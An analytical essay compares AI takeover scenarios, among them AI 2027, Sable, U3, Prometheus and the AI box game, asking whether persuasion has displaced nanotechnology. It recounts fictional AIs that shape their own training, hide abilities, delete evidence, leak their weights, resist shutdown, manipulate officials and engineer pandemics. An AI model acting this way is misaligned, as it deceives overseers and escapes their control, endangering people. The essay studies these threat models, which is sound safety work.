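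In the argument Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, a sceptic complains that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of the assumptions look subtly wrong. The other side replies that the safety cases are convincing, nothing bad has happened and the sceptic is refusing to admit a mistake. Agent-5 doesn't need to take part, because its record is already that side's best argument.

The least convincing part of the plot is how quickly the military comes to rely on OpenBrain's AI. In late 2026, the Department of Defense is adopting the company's systems slowly because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. By 2028, it is putting Agent-5 in charge of weapons. The arms race explains why generals would want to hurry. But if the military moved more slowly, an AI with human-level lobbying skill would have to keep everyone's trust for several more years, and somebody might find the flaw in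 the tool during that time.

### When people withdraw their trust

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and humans remain in control. This supports the idea that the outcome depends on trust, but Kokotajlo has since admitted that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", although it would probably find some way to resist. He writes this in the commentary to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 does resist.

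The new scenario also has three American companies nearly tied, whereas *AI 2027* had one clear leader. Its author lists a few smaller changes, including a larger role for the AIs' persuasive and manipulative abilities. But Agent-4's first attempts at persuasion and manipulation don't save it.

The American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's AI that is much better aligned, to test each other. Agent-4 has already deleted the worst evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts can't reach a clear verdict, but the President has Agent-4 shut down. Meanwhile, Chinese hackers have stolen a copy of Agent-4, which secretly let them. China's leading AI, by now Agent-4's ally, steers Chinese experts towards doubting the American test results. Most of them come to think that Agent-4 is probably the better-aligned system,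 but China freezes its copy anyway.

In both countries, Agent-4 and its ally confuse or persuade the experts, but the leaders still switch Agent-4 off. They can do this because each country has another AI that is nearly as good. Agent-4 realizes this and looks for governments that don't have such an alternative.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 never tries to escape because it expects to do better by staying. In this story, it leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. It also writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to become a tool of American dominance. It admits that they have good reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less. It tells them they can watch everything it does and shut it down whenever they like. For leaders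 who might be tempted, it adds that its abilities are also useful for personal and political gain.

The United States threatens sanctions against any country that accepts. It offers countries that agree to inspections access to Elara-3 and a share of American computing power. Its closest allies all side with it, but over a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse to sign and start using Agent-4, at first only for low-stakes tasks.

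A good human diplomat could have written Agent-4's letter. It contains little that these governments didn't already fear, and it succeeds mainly where the alternative is dependence on the United States. Agent-4 then secretly helps criminals and terrorists so that governments need its help against them. Crime falls sharply in the countries that let it assist the police. As the world moves closer to war, many governments also let it choose targets for their drones and missiles. Where governments refuse, it hacks into their military software.

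Even then, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. They push for a war, but the American response to an Iranian drone attack is too restrained to start one. They settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth. Elara-3 persuades the White House to accept the deal by describing the risks honestly.

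An AI that tries much harder to persuade people ends up with a deal, while the AI in *AI 2027* takes everything by lobbying and being useful. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the story that ends in a deal also assumes slightly easier alignment and a more competent American government. But it suggests that Agent-4 loses more when the two leading AI powers stop using it than it gains by persuading a dozen others to start.

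One reader objected in the comments that evidence of misalignment would make headlines for a day before the government and the public returned to their usual arguments. If that reader is right, a misaligned AI needs even less persuasion than the author supposes, because it doesn't have to earn the trust of people who wouldn't switch it off anyway.

### Sable's helpers

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sable tries to influence far more people than Agent-5 does at first, but asks much less of most of them. It begins by deceptively shaping its own training. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, describes how a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. Sable knows Galvanic will train it further on the results, so while working on the problems it repeats the thoughts it wants future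 versions of itself to have, and the training reinforces them. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention.

Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies on their networks start working together, steal Sable's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips, using some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. Sable breaks into Galvanic and replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model meant for the public, with a model of its own design. When Galvanic releases it, Sable can give individual attention to every person on Earth.

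Over the next two months, Sable befriends isolated people, runs scams, influences lobbyists and supplies criminal organisations with sophisticated tools. It also earns honest money as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for the interviews. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, a 2025 review of the book, mentions "AI cults" whose members happily serve Sable. The review also describes a robotics and bioweapons laboratory in a remote barn, funded by a person whom Sable manipulated through gambling wins. Sable also looks for other laboratories by bribing researchers, funding dubious foreign institutes and promoting laboratory software with built-in AI.

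Human cult leaders, fraudsters and gangsters already recruit people for most of these jobs, so human-level persuasion could be enough for Sable. Each helper resembles the man with the beaker in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, but Sable has a great many helpers, and some keep working for months. If one goes to the police, Sable can continue with the others.

The Spectator's reviewer argues that an AI that has to trick, bribe, frighten or seduce people is vulnerable, because they could still shut it down. This is a good argument about an AI in a single data centre, but it applies less and less to Sable as its copies spread.

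Yudkowsky and Soares don't think any particular group of helpers is essential. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's companion site, they imagine a world that has locked down the internet and its DNA laboratories. They write that a superintelligence would find another channel, perhaps by starting a religion or by buying robots to build a secret laboratory. As in Bostrom's account, persuasion is one of several interchangeable routes, so removing it alone would change little.

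### The pandemic, and the return of molecular machines

Three months later, Sable's main worry is competition. It has sabotaged many rival AI projects, but it can't reach those in some military laboratories, which keep their computers off the internet. It wants to weaken humanity without losing the people who keep its own computers running. It therefore builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine and uses it to design a virus that will let it choose whom to save.

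The virus escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco, helped by a distracted security monitor and by neighbours playing the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. The authorities arrest a researcher, another dupe given a single task, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus because his AI suggested it. The logs show his AI repeatedly warning him against the plan.

People who catch the virus have something like a mild cold and then, about a month later, develop 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of the cancers. Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after analysing a patient's genome for an hour, so humanity gives it every suitable chip in the world. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. With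 so many workers gone, all resistance to automation disappears. The cancers later return, and humanoid robots replace the workers who die.

People rely on Sable-mini whether or not they trust it, because a patient who gives it up dies of cancer. Officials in *AI 2027* could give up Agent-5 and would just work more slowly. Sable makes people depend on it through biology, as the freight company's AI did. Without the virus, it would have to win over employers and governments more slowly.

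Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even the pandemic is optional. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that the story could have jumped straight from Sable's first night to superintelligence, and in that version Sable would hardly need to persuade anybody.

Molecular nanotechnology returns at the end. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own mind well enough to redesign it and quickly becomes superintelligent. In about a week it develops tiny factories that improve on ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in living cells. These lead to machines that copy themselves, perhaps once an hour, and closely resemble the diamondoid bacteria in *AGI Ruin*.

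In *AGI Ruin* the machines carry out the takeover, but in the book they arrive later, when a shrinking human population is already working alongside robots that Sable controls. Without the machines, humans would still have lost control, but Sable would need its remaining workers for longer, and it might never boil the oceans to cool its reactors, which it does in the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares stand by this ending more firmly than by the middle of the story. They call it their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible" on If Anyone Builds It. Sable's cults and helpers are therefore not evidence that they have lost interest in nanotechnology.

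80,000 Hours has also retold the plot for an audience used to chatbots. Its *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video version by its channel, AI in Context. The channel's list of changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has eight main entries, all about how Sable thinks, learns or uses other versions of itself. For example, the new Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, as current language models do. The makers shortened other parts of the plot, including the pandemic, but none of the eight entries changes how Sable recruits people. Since the list isn't complete, this is only mild evidence that they thought the book's portrayal of the AI needed more updating than its portrayal of people.

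### A story with less persuasion

Not every recent story relies so heavily on trust. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI called U3 takes over mainly through computers, war and disease. According to a published abstract of the story, U3 automates research inside the company that built it, while geopolitical and commercial competition leads people to ignore warnings about its goals. It pretends to cooperate, secretly takes control of the company's computer systems, sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself around the world, including to rival nations.

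U3 then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, so that they can't unite against it. Next it releases several engineered pathogens. Some are forms of mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Society collapses. U3 works from hidden industrial bases with human collaborators it has recruited, and outgrows what is left of the world's governments. Finally, it confines the few survivors to places it manages.

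The fabricated intelligence deceives governments, but U3 doesn't need them to like it, consult it or even know that it is involved. A human spy agency could forge evidence of an enemy attack, so the plot would probably still work if U3 were only as persuasive as a human. It would be much less likely to work without superhuman hacking or biology. The company's reliance on U3 matters early on, because that is how U3 comes to run its research, but after that U3 takes most of what it needs by stealth or force.

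In a short 2024 story from *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an AI persuades its own company to deploy it more widely. This AI resembles Agent-5 more than U3.

### The four questions answered

The scenario in the last column of the table ends in a deal, so the first answer in that column is about whether Agent-4 would still get the deal.

| Question | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable | Clymer's U3 | AI Futures Project's competing AIs |
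|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plot survive with persuasion at a human level? | Yes, according to its authors | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Who is persuaded? | A committee, senior officials, then the public | Many separate helpers, then patients and their governments | Governments at war, some collaborators | The leaders of over a dozen countries |
| What does persuasion buy? | Lasting authority | Errands, then time to replace the workforce | A war and some labour | Computing power and control of some weapons |
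| How many later steps need them to stay persuaded? | Three | One | One or two | Two |

The three steps in *AI 2027* that need people to stay persuaded are Agent-5's spread through the government, its deployment in the military and the building of the robot factories. Someone could count only the first, because the other two come after December 2027, which *AI 2027* says was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. But humans lose that chance partly because hardly anyone in power wants to use it. If the generals had turned against Agent-5 in early 2028, before the factories produced a million robots a month, it would have had to fight with far fewer machines.

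Sable needs people to accept Sable-mini's help until robots can replace them. U3 needs the war to continue until its pathogens are ready, and it may need its collaborators after that. In the scenario with competing AIs, Agent-4 needs its host governments to keep running it while it infiltrates their weapons, and then until it can make its threats credible.

None of the four plots clearly needs superpersuasion. They differ much more in how long the AI relies on people who could turn against it, which depends partly on how fast it can build robots. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told The Spectator that "we can do pathetically little" with today's robots and that deploying them takes far longer than anyone imagines. He concludes that people would have time to stop a hostile AI, which is true if they notice that it is hostile and want to stop it. If the robots took twenty years and the AI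 were as useful as Agent-5, it would have to keep people's trust throughout, but by the end a generation of officials would never have done the job without it.

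## The view that little has changed

People who worried about AI were already arguing about persuasion in 2002, and they kept writing about it through the years when the nanotechnology stories were best known. A reader who skips that writing and goes straight from Yudkowsky's man with the beaker to Agent-5's committee will probably conclude that takeover stories have switched from chemistry to persuasion.

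### Talking the AI out of its box

Six years before he published the mail-order protein story, Yudkowsky was trying to show that an AI could escape just by talking. Some people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI on sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with its programmers until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI would convince somebody to let it out, but supporters of the proposal replied that they could always say no.

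Yudkowsky offered to play a confined AI himself. He and a sceptic would talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and he would pay the sceptic if he couldn't persuade them to let him out. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. He talked his way out both times but refused to explain how.

After the second game he wrote rules for future players. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason, even a bad one. The players may reveal only the outcome, so people who hear that a gatekeeper lost can't know that the winning argument would have failed on them.

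The secrecy also makes the games hard to learn from, because an outsider can't tell whether a gatekeeper changed his mind or just wanted other people to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is an account by someone who lost one of the later games.

These games don't fit the removal test well. Yudkowsky wanted to show what a superhuman AI could do, but the player was human, so any gatekeeper who gave in gave in to human-level persuasion. The rules help the AI player, though, because one gatekeeper decides alone and can't consult friends or make the AI talk to a committee. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has ten members who can argue with each other. But a gatekeeper knows that the AI player is trying to get out, while most of the committee thinks Agent-5 is on its side.

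### Trust first, then persuasion

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with a story in which persuasion matters at least as much as in *AI 2027*. Nautilus also published the story, under the title *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, the Omegas, a secret team at a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus and keep it off the internet. They first use it to do small online jobs for money, then to make animated series. Three months after launch, their media company earns over $100 million a day.

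The Omegas spend some of this money on free, ad-free news channels. For at least a year, the channels mainly try to win trust through good local reporting and investigations into corruption. In divided countries, each political faction gets its own channel. The Omegas call the next phase "persuasion". Prometheus designs sequences of videos that each change the viewer's mind a little and make them want to watch another. Voters come to support seven slogans, including tax cuts, open borders and lower military spending. Most of these policies weaken national governments. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslide victories with candidates Prometheus has picked, and an alliance funded by the Omegas' companies gradually becomes a world government.

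Agent-5 proceeds in the same order, earning trust before using it. But Prometheus takes its orders from people, so its story is about humans taking over with an AI's help. The only rulers who fall by force are a few dictators and others who violently resist. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of Tegmark's book, Impett points out that Tegmark insists Prometheus would eventually break free of its makers.

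The plot might not work if Prometheus were only as persuasive as a good human campaign team, since no such team could make a different course of videos for every kind of viewer in every country. But the Omegas also rely heavily on money. Before Prometheus, the poorer half of the world's population earned about 4% of global income. If the Omegas' companies took in a fifth of the world's income and gave a fifth of that to the poorer half, they would double its income. An ordinary political party that could do this would also win many elections, though perhaps not everywhere.

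### Kokotajlo before *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo was writing about persuasion five years before *AI 2027*, on which he was lead author. In *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), he expected AI to get gradually better at influencing people. He expected defences to improve too, so society would become worse at working out what is true, but not massively worse. His examples included news feeds that choose what people see, chatbots, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and suggests what to say next. He thought small improvements would matter, and that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

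In this essay, people mostly use the tools on each other and on themselves, which strengthens their existing ideologies and makes them harder to leave. Kokotajlo's subtitle raised the possibility of "AI takeover", but a reader objected that this scenario wasn't really a takeover, and he agreed that the subtitle was a mistake. In the same discussion he sketched a plot that clearly would be a takeover, in which an AI persuades people to conquer the world for it and the soldiers, managers and engineers are all human.

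A year later, in *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to describe the near future in detail, one year at a time, treating the years he had already written as fact when he wrote the next. In his version of 2024, political campaigns use polls to find which content moves people towards a chosen opinion, and train models to produce more of it. Developers reward chatbots partly for convincing users to hold "better views". By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, which many treat as friends.

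In *What 2026 looks like*, companies, parties and governments do the persuading, and the AIs don't plot anything themselves. The story ends before anyone loses control. In a note he added later, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished chapter for 2027 included an AI takeover, but that he had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. *AI 2027* is his second attempt at that chapter.

Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He added that the effect could be as large as he had predicted without anybody noticing, or close to nothing. He had already written in the later note that he was a bit less worried about AI persuasion than in 2021, though he wasn't sure why, so his worry seems to have eased slightly before he wrote the best-known story about an AI that wins people's trust. Both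 of his early pieces also came out before ChatGPT, and any explanation based on chat assistants has to account for that.

### Nobody dies of being persuaded

Persuasion and nanotechnology mostly serve different purposes in these stories, so it is also misleading to say that one has replaced the other. As a means of killing, the diamondoid bacteria of *AGI Ruin* have mostly been replaced by the engineered diseases of Sable, U3 and Agent-5's successor, with some help from robots. Even that change is smaller than it looks, since Bostrom had already mentioned an engineered organism as an alternative in 2014.

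The AI's weapons may have changed, but in older plots, as in recent ones, it has to persuade people before it can use them. Yudkowsky's rules for the box game cover the case where the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device. This doesn't count as a win for the AI player, because the gatekeeper hasn't decided to free it, but Yudkowsky acknowledges in the rules that a real AI could obviously use such a blueprint to escape. Even in that example, a person has to accept the blueprint before the device can do anything.

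This is a good argument about killing, but nanotechnology also replaced the human workforce in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's older plots, and a virus can't mine copper or run a chip factory. Agent-5 and Sable have to keep people working for them until the robots are built, so in these two plots persuasion and reliance do temporarily replace some of what nanotechnology did.

### A few famous texts

Yudkowsky wrote both versions of the mail-order protein story, and Kokotajlo led the work on *AI 2027*. Differences between that story and *AI 2027* could therefore come from the writers as much as from the periods in which they wrote.

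The change looks smaller when each writer is compared with his own earlier work. Kokotajlo has been interested in persuasion since at least 2020. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, If Anyone Builds It, still ends with molecular machines, although its AI, Sable, also has human helpers. He and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Cults and bribed researchers are easier to follow than a sudden jump to superintelligence, so they may have included them more to help readers than because they expect events to happen that way.

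Other recent work, such as Clymer's story about U3, gives persuasion a smaller role. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, has a page called *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, which presents this kind of takeover as one of many possible narratives.

Still, Kokotajlo isn't the only writer who expects an AI to win over people in charge. The short story in *AI Emergency Preparedness* used a similar idea a year before *AI 2027*. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the first and most obvious targets. They may also be easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. This is plausible, although a chief executive also hears from safety staff and competitors, who have reasons to point out the AI's flaws.

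A change in which stories are famous would also matter. If most officials who read any takeover story read *AI 2027*, they will watch for an AI that gives them good advice, even if the average writer has changed nothing. But this would show a change in what people read, not that writers in general had moved away from nanotechnology.

### The stories side by side

The removal test in this table applies only to persuasion. The box game and *Persuasion Tools* don't appear because neither has a full plot.

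| Story | Date | Who is persuaded? | What does persuasion buy? | Does the plot survive the removal test? | Decisive physical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-order proteins | 2008, 2022 | One dupe | A single errand | Yes | Molecular nanotechnology |
| Bostrom's secret preparation | 2014 | The AI's programmers, perhaps some helpers | Internet access, labour and time | Yes, because hacking or money can replace it | A weapon that may copy itself, such as nanotechnology or an engineered organism |
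| Prometheus | 2017 | News audiences and voters | Lasting authority, for the humans who run it | Doubtful | New technology and robots, with no weapon of mass killing |
| The divided internet of 2026 | 2021 | Internet users | Loyalty to an ideology | No takeover to test | None |
| Clippy | 2022 | Sales staff and much of the online public | Errands and a few days of distraction | Probably | Hacked computers, with nanomachines at the end |
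| *AI Emergency Preparedness* | 2024 | Company officials | Wider deployment | Probably | Very uncertain, according to the paper |
| Agent-5, race ending | 2025 | A committee, senior officials, then the public | Lasting authority | Yes, according to its authors | Robots, then biological weapons |
| Sable | 2025 | Many separate helpers, then patients and their governments | Errands, then time to replace the workforce | Yes | A virus and robots, with molecular machines at the end |
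| U3 | 2025 | Governments at war, some collaborators | A war and some labour | Probably | Engineered pathogens |
| Agent-4 against its competitors | 2026 | The leaders of over a dozen countries | Computing power and lasting control of some weapons | Probably, though it ends in a deal | Drones and missiles, mostly as a threat |

The table doesn't support the claim that persuasion is new, or that recent plots require AIs to be more persuasive than earlier plots did. The plot that comes closest to requiring superpersuasion dates from 2017.

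Still, what the AI gains through persuasion has changed. In some leading stories from 2024 to 2026, a misaligned AI persuades people to give it lasting authority, which it uses repeatedly. In the best-known older stories, it needed people to run a single errand, give it a way onto the internet or leave it alone for a while. The main exception is Prometheus, where the authority goes to the Omegas.

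Kokotajlo and Lifland give a very small example of this in a note about shopping. At first, most people won't let an AI buy anything without asking them. Over the next few years, as the AIs become more reliable, automatic approval of small purchases becomes normal. Nobody has to argue for it, and people can still withdraw permission, but they have less and less reason to think about it.

The sample is small and hand-picked. Its ten stories are either well known or bear on persuasion, and half come from Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo or people who worked with them. If wider deployment counts as lasting authority, the AI gains lasting authority through persuasion in four of the ten, and three of those four date from 2024 or later. That could easily be chance. A random split of the ten stories into five "old" and five "new" would put at least three of the four in the new group about 26% of the time. If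 wider deployment doesn't count, the AI gains lasting authority this way in two recent stories and one older one.

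## First explanation: writers wanted to avoid disputed physics

Writers may have given people a bigger part in their plots because many readers doubt that nanomachines are possible. Nobody has built molecular nanotechnology of the kind *AGI Ruin* describes, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. A reader who thinks it impossible will stop believing the story at that step, even if the rest is good. Chief executives, lobbyists and flattery already exist, so a writer who uses them has less to defend.

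Some readers made this complaint on LessWrong. The post *For FAI* ("friendly AI") compares building molecular machines to making any Lego structure by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. It argues that such machines are less likely than human-level or superhuman AI, so a story that needs both is harder to accept than one that needs only the AI. Émile Torres, a critic of the effective altruism movement, called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and cited them as a reason to dismiss the risk from AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, said they were among the things that had made it feel unreal to him.

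So these stories did lose some readers because of nanotechnology. The explanation is correct only if writers also noticed this and changed their plots because of it.

### Strong bonds and weak ones

Yudkowsky's case for nanomachines starts with the difference between flesh and diamond. In diamond, each carbon atom forms covalent bonds with four neighbours by sharing electrons. Breaking a mole of these bonds (about 6 × 10²³) takes about 350 kilojoules.

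Proteins also contain covalent bonds, which link their amino acids into a chain, but mostly weaker forces hold the chain in its folded shape. Breaking a mole of hydrogen bonds, which also hold ice together, takes roughly 10 to 40 kilojoules. For van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring atoms, the figure is a few kilojoules at most. A protein has many of these weak contacts, but its chain also has a strong tendency to unfold. As a result, a typical folded protein is only about 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole more stable than an unfolded one, less than a fifth of the energy needed to break a mole of carbon–carbon bonds.

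Yudkowsky calls these weaker forces "static cling". He argues that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so flesh tears long before its covalent bonds give way. In his view, evolution hasn't fixed this because each small change has to be useful when it appears, so evolution rarely finds a design that needs several new parts at once. An intelligent designer could find such designs, and he thinks a superintelligence could make bacterium-sized machines with strong bonds throughout, which would easily rip open human cells.

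In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the pseudonymous writer bhauth replied that a bond's mechanical strength depends on how steeply its energy rises as it stretches, not on the bond energy itself, and that the strength of a large piece of material depends heavily on its internal structure. Thin films of manufactured diamond break at a tension of 230 to 410 megapascals, which makes them no stronger than ordinary structural steel. Spider silk, which is a protein, can be stronger than steel. Yudkowsky's point about weak joints also applies to diamond, because real diamond has flaws.

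One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that nanotechnology could arrange a material's internal structure well enough to bring the material close to its theoretical strength. That may be true, but the commenter assumes that the AI already has the disputed technology.

Most of this argument about strength has little to do with takeover. As another commenter observed, humans can already make very strong materials and can't kill everyone with them. Whether anything microscopic could build with diamond matters much more. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think that enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, physically couldn't make it. bhauth called this "very wrong". Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive fragments of molecules, and producing them takes extreme conditions that only a large container can hold. Bodies make bone from calcium phosphate because its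 ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them.

The hardest step is bonding a carbon atom to its fourth neighbour. Many reactions that join carbon atoms briefly form a double bond, and an atom with three fixed bonds has no room for one. A commenter who had suggested a way for enzymes to do it agreed that this would make the step very hard, but could still think of a few routes that might work.

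### Placing atoms by force

Mechanosynthesis, another proposed method besides enzymes, would use a tiny tool to push each reactive piece into exactly the right position. This might make it possible to build things that ordinary chemistry never would, which relies on molecules colliding at random in a liquid or gas until they react.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to try this with diamond. They planned to place a few atoms, then assemble complicated structures under computer control, then run many tools at once, and finally build a factory that could build another factory. They hoped to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

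One of the group's simulations shows why placing even two atoms is difficult. The simulated tool is a small cage of carbon atoms, with two germanium atoms at its tip that hold a pair of carbon atoms.

1. The tool moves down until the pair bonds to the diamond surface. This releases about 3 electronvolts, or roughly 290 kilojoules per mole.
2. The tool pulls away. This takes about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by pulling hard enough.
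3. The pair has to stay on the surface. But it takes less energy for the pair to come back up with the tool, so it often does.

In the simulation, the tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five. A version with silicon at the tip failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more detailed simulation. But in the original calculations, two loaded tools would also fuse if they touched, and a loaded tool could pull hydrogen atoms off another and become useless. This would be a serious problem for a factory with millions of tools packed together.

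The only experimental team to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had written a detailed criticism of such proposals in 2004. From 2008, his team spent ten months on diamond and got a few images of its surface, but they were too blurry to show whether a tool had put two atoms down. The team then moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch that a tool could flip. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

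A computational physicist who reviewed the subject in 2023 guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that they were very far off, noting that 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with individual xenon atoms, nobody had used such a tool to build even a crude three-dimensional structure. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

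The project's failure is only weak evidence that the machines are impossible. The project was short of money, and a single team worked on diamond for less than a year. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first championed molecular manufacturing, had deliberately picked diamond as a hard test case and didn't think a factory would need to make it. But the project does show that the argument about strong bonds overlooks a problem, which is that a machine that builds things has to release its materials as well as hold them, and stronger bonds make them harder to release.

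Drexler had also moved away from the idea of runaway nanotechnology well before Yudkowsky published his mail-order protein story. In 1986 he warned about "grey goo", machines that copy themselves out of control. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports on a later paper in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. In a separate comment, he called the popular grey goo scenarios "fantasies" that had grown out of quite different statements in his first book.

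He didn't think self-copying machines were physically impossible, so critics of *AGI Ruin* can't simply quote him. But a takeover plot needs self-copying much more than a manufacturer does. An AI whose machines can copy themselves can start with one beaker. Otherwise, it needs factories that somebody has to build and power.

### What a million superintelligences could do

Yudkowsky's defenders mostly don't claim that human scientists were close. One of them argued in the comments on the 2023 review that it should have asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, since they could do far more research than humans have done so far. The commenter compared the sceptics to someone in 1600 who called flying machines impossible because no craftsman of the time could build one. The reviewer replied that a person in 1600 who said flying machines were at least a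 hundred years away would have been right.

The commenter and the reviewer gave similarly low odds to diamondoid machines. The commenter guessed there was about a 50% chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing", but only about a 5% chance that it would consist of diamondoid. The reviewer put diamondoid machines somewhere between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, though perhaps not by much. Somebody else made a similar point in reply to an earlier post by bhauth, which argued that grey goo was unlikely. They said that life is a self-copying chemistry that has covered a planet.

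Their real disagreement was about how long the experiments would take. The reviewer thought a hidden AI would either have to rely on human laboratory staff, who would work at human speed, or first build an automated laboratory, which would itself require people and probably several years. The commenter didn't think secrecy was necessary and imagined the superintelligences working with "an obedient human nation of servants". With people doing the physical work, a specialised laboratory might take less than a year.

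The reviewer asked why nobody in this obedient nation would warn the rest of the world, and why the AIs would need nanotechnology if they could control minds well enough to prevent a warning.

The time needed for laboratory work supports this explanation better than any argument about chemical bonds. In the 2008 story, the AI needs one stranger and about a week. If molecular machines take years of laboratory work, the AI has to get a great many people to do that work before it has the machines. A writer who accepts that experiments are slow but keeps nanotechnology in the plot therefore has to write a long section about human cooperation first. The AI could get that cooperation with wages or threats, but those years are easier to fill if the AI is a trusted adviser.

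### "Covalently bonded" bacteria

Yudkowsky responded to the criticism by changing his wording. He wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis.

The new phrase didn't help much. Covalent bonds are the most common bonds in organic chemistry, and every bacterium is full of them, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from ordinary bacteria. Critics also complained that it made the idea hard to look up. Yudkowsky meant that his machines would have strong bonds where living things rely on weak ones. Several people with chemical training understood this, even if some disliked his wording.

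This is the clearest case of a writer of takeover stories responding to readers' doubts about the physics. He thought they objected to a detail of the chemistry, so he dropped that detail but kept the machines. A writer who wanted to avoid the dispute altogether would have given the AI a different tool.

Yudkowsky had a reason for not doing that, which came out when other people proposed substitutes.

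### Why not a pandemic?

One commenter suggested to him that he could frighten people without going much beyond existing biology. "Ten pandemics a month" would probably make the point without an argument about the hardness of diamond.

Yudkowsky replied that pandemics couldn't take the place of nanotechnology in his argument. Until an AI can make its own electricity and chips, he argued, it makes no sense for it to kill the people who keep its computers running, and a virus can't make those things for it. He thought algae might, since they are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and a superintelligence might repurpose them to make computing hardware. He also worried that a pandemic would make readers think of a Hollywood film in which humans defeat the disease and then hunt down the AI.

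Another commenter had tried a pandemic story on sceptical listeners who insisted on a concrete example. In this version, the AI also controls a medicine that holds the disease off without curing it. It gives the medicine to a small workforce chosen as unlikely to cause trouble. These workers maintain its hardware and start building its new industry while everyone else dies. Listeners seemed to find this more convincing and "less sci-fi" than nanotechnology, though the commenter said they had tried it on fewer than ten people.

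That is very little evidence, and the commenter was judging the listeners' reactions informally. But the commenter did give up nanotechnology for exactly the reason this explanation proposes, and replaced it with a disease. The people in the story obey because they will die if they don't. The plot also answers Yudkowsky's objection, since the survivors do the work that his algae would have done. Patients in the 2025 book similarly depend on Sable for their cancer treatment, although the similarity doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares got the idea from this exchange.

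Another participant asked why the AI would need new machines at all. Much of the world economy provides food, housing and entertainment for humans, so an AI that had killed everyone would have to keep only a small part of it going, and existing robots might manage that for long enough. Yudkowsky answered that existing robots under moderately intelligent control couldn't rebuild an economy after it collapsed, but he expected a superintelligence could do it with the same robots. This makes nanotechnology less essential to his view than his first reply suggested. It is also a large claim, and nobody in the exchange worked out how many robots there are or which jobs they can do.

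### Does changing the story weaken the argument?

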